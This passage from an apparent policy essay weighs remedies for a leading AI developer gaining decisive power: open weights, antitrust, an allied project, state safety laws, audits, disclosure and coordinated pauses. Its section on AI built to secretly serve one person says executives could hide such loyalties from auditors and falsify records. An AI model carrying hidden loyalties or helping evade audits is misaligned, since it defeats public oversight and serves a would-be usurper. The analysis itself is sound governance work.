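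Konwinski points out that the early internet could have become a closed system run by telecommunications and computing companies. Its designers chose open standards instead, and people built new services without asking permission. He wants a similar "research commons" for AI, with public and charitable funding, large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. He expects the commons to improve safety, because more researchers could find mistakes.

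But Konwinski accepts that such a commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. It would therefore do little to reduce a leader's advantage or weaken premise 1. It would mainly help by employing experts who could check the leader's claims without depending on the leader for a job.

Open weights spread capability more directly, since a developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded. They limit what a leader can charge customers who don't need the best AI. They also weaken premise 2, because people who oppose a seizure of power would have capable AI of their own.

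The main drawback of open weights and published methods is that they leave the leader less time for alignment work. A leader that is a year ahead can spend nine months on alignment and still be three months ahead. If they reduce its lead to three months, the same work would leave it six months behind. In most race models, a leader in that position takes fewer precautions. Open weights also let careless or malicious users remove a model's safeguards.

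Complete openness might avoid the first problem by removing any chance to overtake, as in Gan's model, but real companies share only some of their discoveries. Partial sharing can shorten a lead while leaving followers a good chance of overtaking, so it may be worse for safety than either secrecy or full openness. Publishing alignment methods has a smaller downside because it mostly makes followers safer, though some of those methods also make AI more capable.

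Governments could also use antitrust law. In the United States, it mainly prohibits agreements that restrain trade, mergers that harm competition, and improper ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A leader that bought its closest competitor might break these rules, but one that got ahead through better research would not. Antitrust cases are also slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and did not win until August 2024, and a lead in AI could become permanent in less time than that.

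### An allied or international project

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership with allied governments and private companies. It would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give allies a strong reason to join.

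The partnership would begin with a pilot project and grow gradually until it absorbed the remaining projects. An international agency would monitor each country's rules, and countries that broke them could not import advanced chips. Belfield considers this enforceable because very few companies make what AI developers need. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has six to 59.

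The proposal weakens premise 3, since several governments would have to agree before the project could try to dominate anyone. But if the project absorbed all the others, no independent developer could check its work or offer its opponents an alternative. Formal votes might also give the allies little control if American soldiers guarded the servers. An American president who seized the sites would control the best AI, and the allies could respond only slowly, for instance by refusing to supply new chip-making machines. Forethought likewise asks what would stop any centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful.

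Forethought suggests a more limited central project that would only pretrain models and test their safety. It would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would give the public better access to AI, but the central project would still have each new model first.

Timing is another problem, because Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, while today's leads last months. He also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, and says the proposals would be much less compelling if it did not. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations in training weakens that assumption.

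### What American rules cover in late 2026

Other proposals would let a leader keep its lead, and the extra time for safety work that the lead provides, but limit how it could use them. Three American documents contain parts of this approach.

The first is California's SB 53, an AI safety law enacted in September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The second is New York's RAISE Act, which developers must comply with from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators replaced much of the act's text with language similar to California's.

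Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York law treats companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue as large developers. The training threshold could become a serious gap, since a leader with very efficient methods might build a dangerous model that falls below it.

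The third document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the Trump administration's new official term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the government was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

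### Outside evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see its unreleased models and internal records. They would weaken premise 4 by finding neglected safety problems that close competitors might have exposed. They could also weaken premise 2 if they were free to report executives who used AI to gain political power.

The Accord's signatories agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator check whether their safety controls work and report to an independent committee of the board. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the role of third-party evaluators "if any" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a developer can comply without using any. Illinois passed a stronger law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not start until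 2028.

Federal legislators have proposed audits as well. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July that would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If those standards replaced stronger state laws, leading AI projects would face less scrutiny.

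Evaluators could fail because the company controls what they see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also hesitate to criticise. Confirming that a company's controls work does not show that it spends enough on alignment, since a leading company could pass an audit of its defences against hacking while cutting its alignment team by half.

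### Disclosure of internal deployment

Disclosing internal deployment would weaken premise 2 by showing the government what it might need to restrain. It would also help with premise 4, because outsiders could ask whether the company had tested a model properly before letting it do research.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. An analysis for the California Legislature says the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Plural Policy's digest of the law says companies can submit the summaries confidentially and that the summaries are exempt from the public records law.

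Confidentiality protects secrets that would help competitors or hackers, but it leaves a few officials to notice any problem, and they would have only the company's summary of its own assessment. Quarterly reports could also become too infrequent if AI research sped up greatly.

Telling the government too much carries some danger, because a president who learned that a company had an extraordinary model might demand it for personal political use. Sending the reports to a legislature or a court as well would reduce this risk, though each additional reader would make a leak more likely.

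### Access for several independent institutions

If courts, legislators, auditors and universities could use the leader's best AI, premise 2 would be weaker, because the institutions that have to resist a seizure of power would have tools as good as those of any company executives attempting one. This access would not necessarily shorten the lead, since an institution can use a model running on the leader's servers without receiving its weights.

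Forethought suggests two stronger requirements. The leader would have to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power accounts for better methods as well as extra chips.

The tenfold limit would leave the leader some time for safety work, but the faster AI advanced, the less time it would leave. If a leader used four times as much computing power each year and its methods became six times as efficient, its effective computing power would grow 24-fold a year. A model with a tenth of the leader's effective computing power would then be about nine months behind. If progress became ten times as fast, the same model would be less than four weeks behind. A limit set in months would not shrink as progress sped up, but the leader could gain a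 much greater advantage in capability before it had to share anything.

Neither the Accord's four layers of controls nor the duties in AGORA's summary of SB 53 include access of this kind. The California law does set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Researchers could use the cluster for their own experiments, but it would not give them access to the leader's models.

A leader could undermine such a requirement by giving outsiders a slower or less capable version. Outsiders could also misuse their access. For example, an employee of one of the institutions might distill the model for a competitor, which would shorten the lead.

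### Rules against AI that serves individuals

A law could ban building AI that secretly serves one person, or that helps a leader break the law. It could also require developers to publish whose instructions each model follows and to have several people approve any change. These rules would weaken premise 2 by making AI a less reliable tool for a coup. They might also discourage people from attempting one, which would weaken premise 3.

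Such rules would not shrink a leader's lead much, because a developer could follow them without slowing its research or helping its competitors. Forethought considers protection against secret loyalties worthwhile whether there is one project or several. Yet neither the Accord's controls nor the duties that AGORA lists for SB 53 specifically address such loyalties. The Accord asks companies to monitor alignment, but a loyalty that a company's own managers ordered would not count as misalignment.

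Enforcement would become difficult if developers learned to hide AI systems' loyalties well. Auditors could inspect training data and records of who changed it, but executives might falsify the records. Governments are also likely to ask for exceptions for military AI, where loyalty to one leader could do the most damage.

### Legal room to coordinate on safety

Evenly matched competitors could also gain time for alignment by slowing down together. This would do little to weaken premises 1 to 3, but it would counter the claim that only a large lead can provide that time. In the United States, such an agreement might break antitrust law.

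Felstead explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds of agreement without weighing anything, including most agreements to restrict output. A joint pause in AI development could look like one of these. Felstead compares four versions of a pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed in 2023:

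| Type of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers agree to pause if a model fails a safety test | High, because a court may see it as a restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
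| Legal requirement | The law orders developers to pause | None |

The government's approval would not fully protect developers from antitrust cases, because private citizens and companies can bring them too. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026) described a lawsuit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

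The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a voluntary accord cannot change antitrust law. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

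Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported narrower protection, backing a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome official guidance. For example, the Justice Department could review a proposed agreement and tell the companies whether it intended to challenge it. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that the law allows officials to accept less competition in return for more safety.

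Even a lawful agreement could fail if a developer kept training in secret, or if a foreign competitor that had not signed caught up. It could also strengthen the leading developers if they wrote it to set a standard that only they could afford to meet. They would then gain time for alignment by shutting out trailing competitors that might have limited their power.
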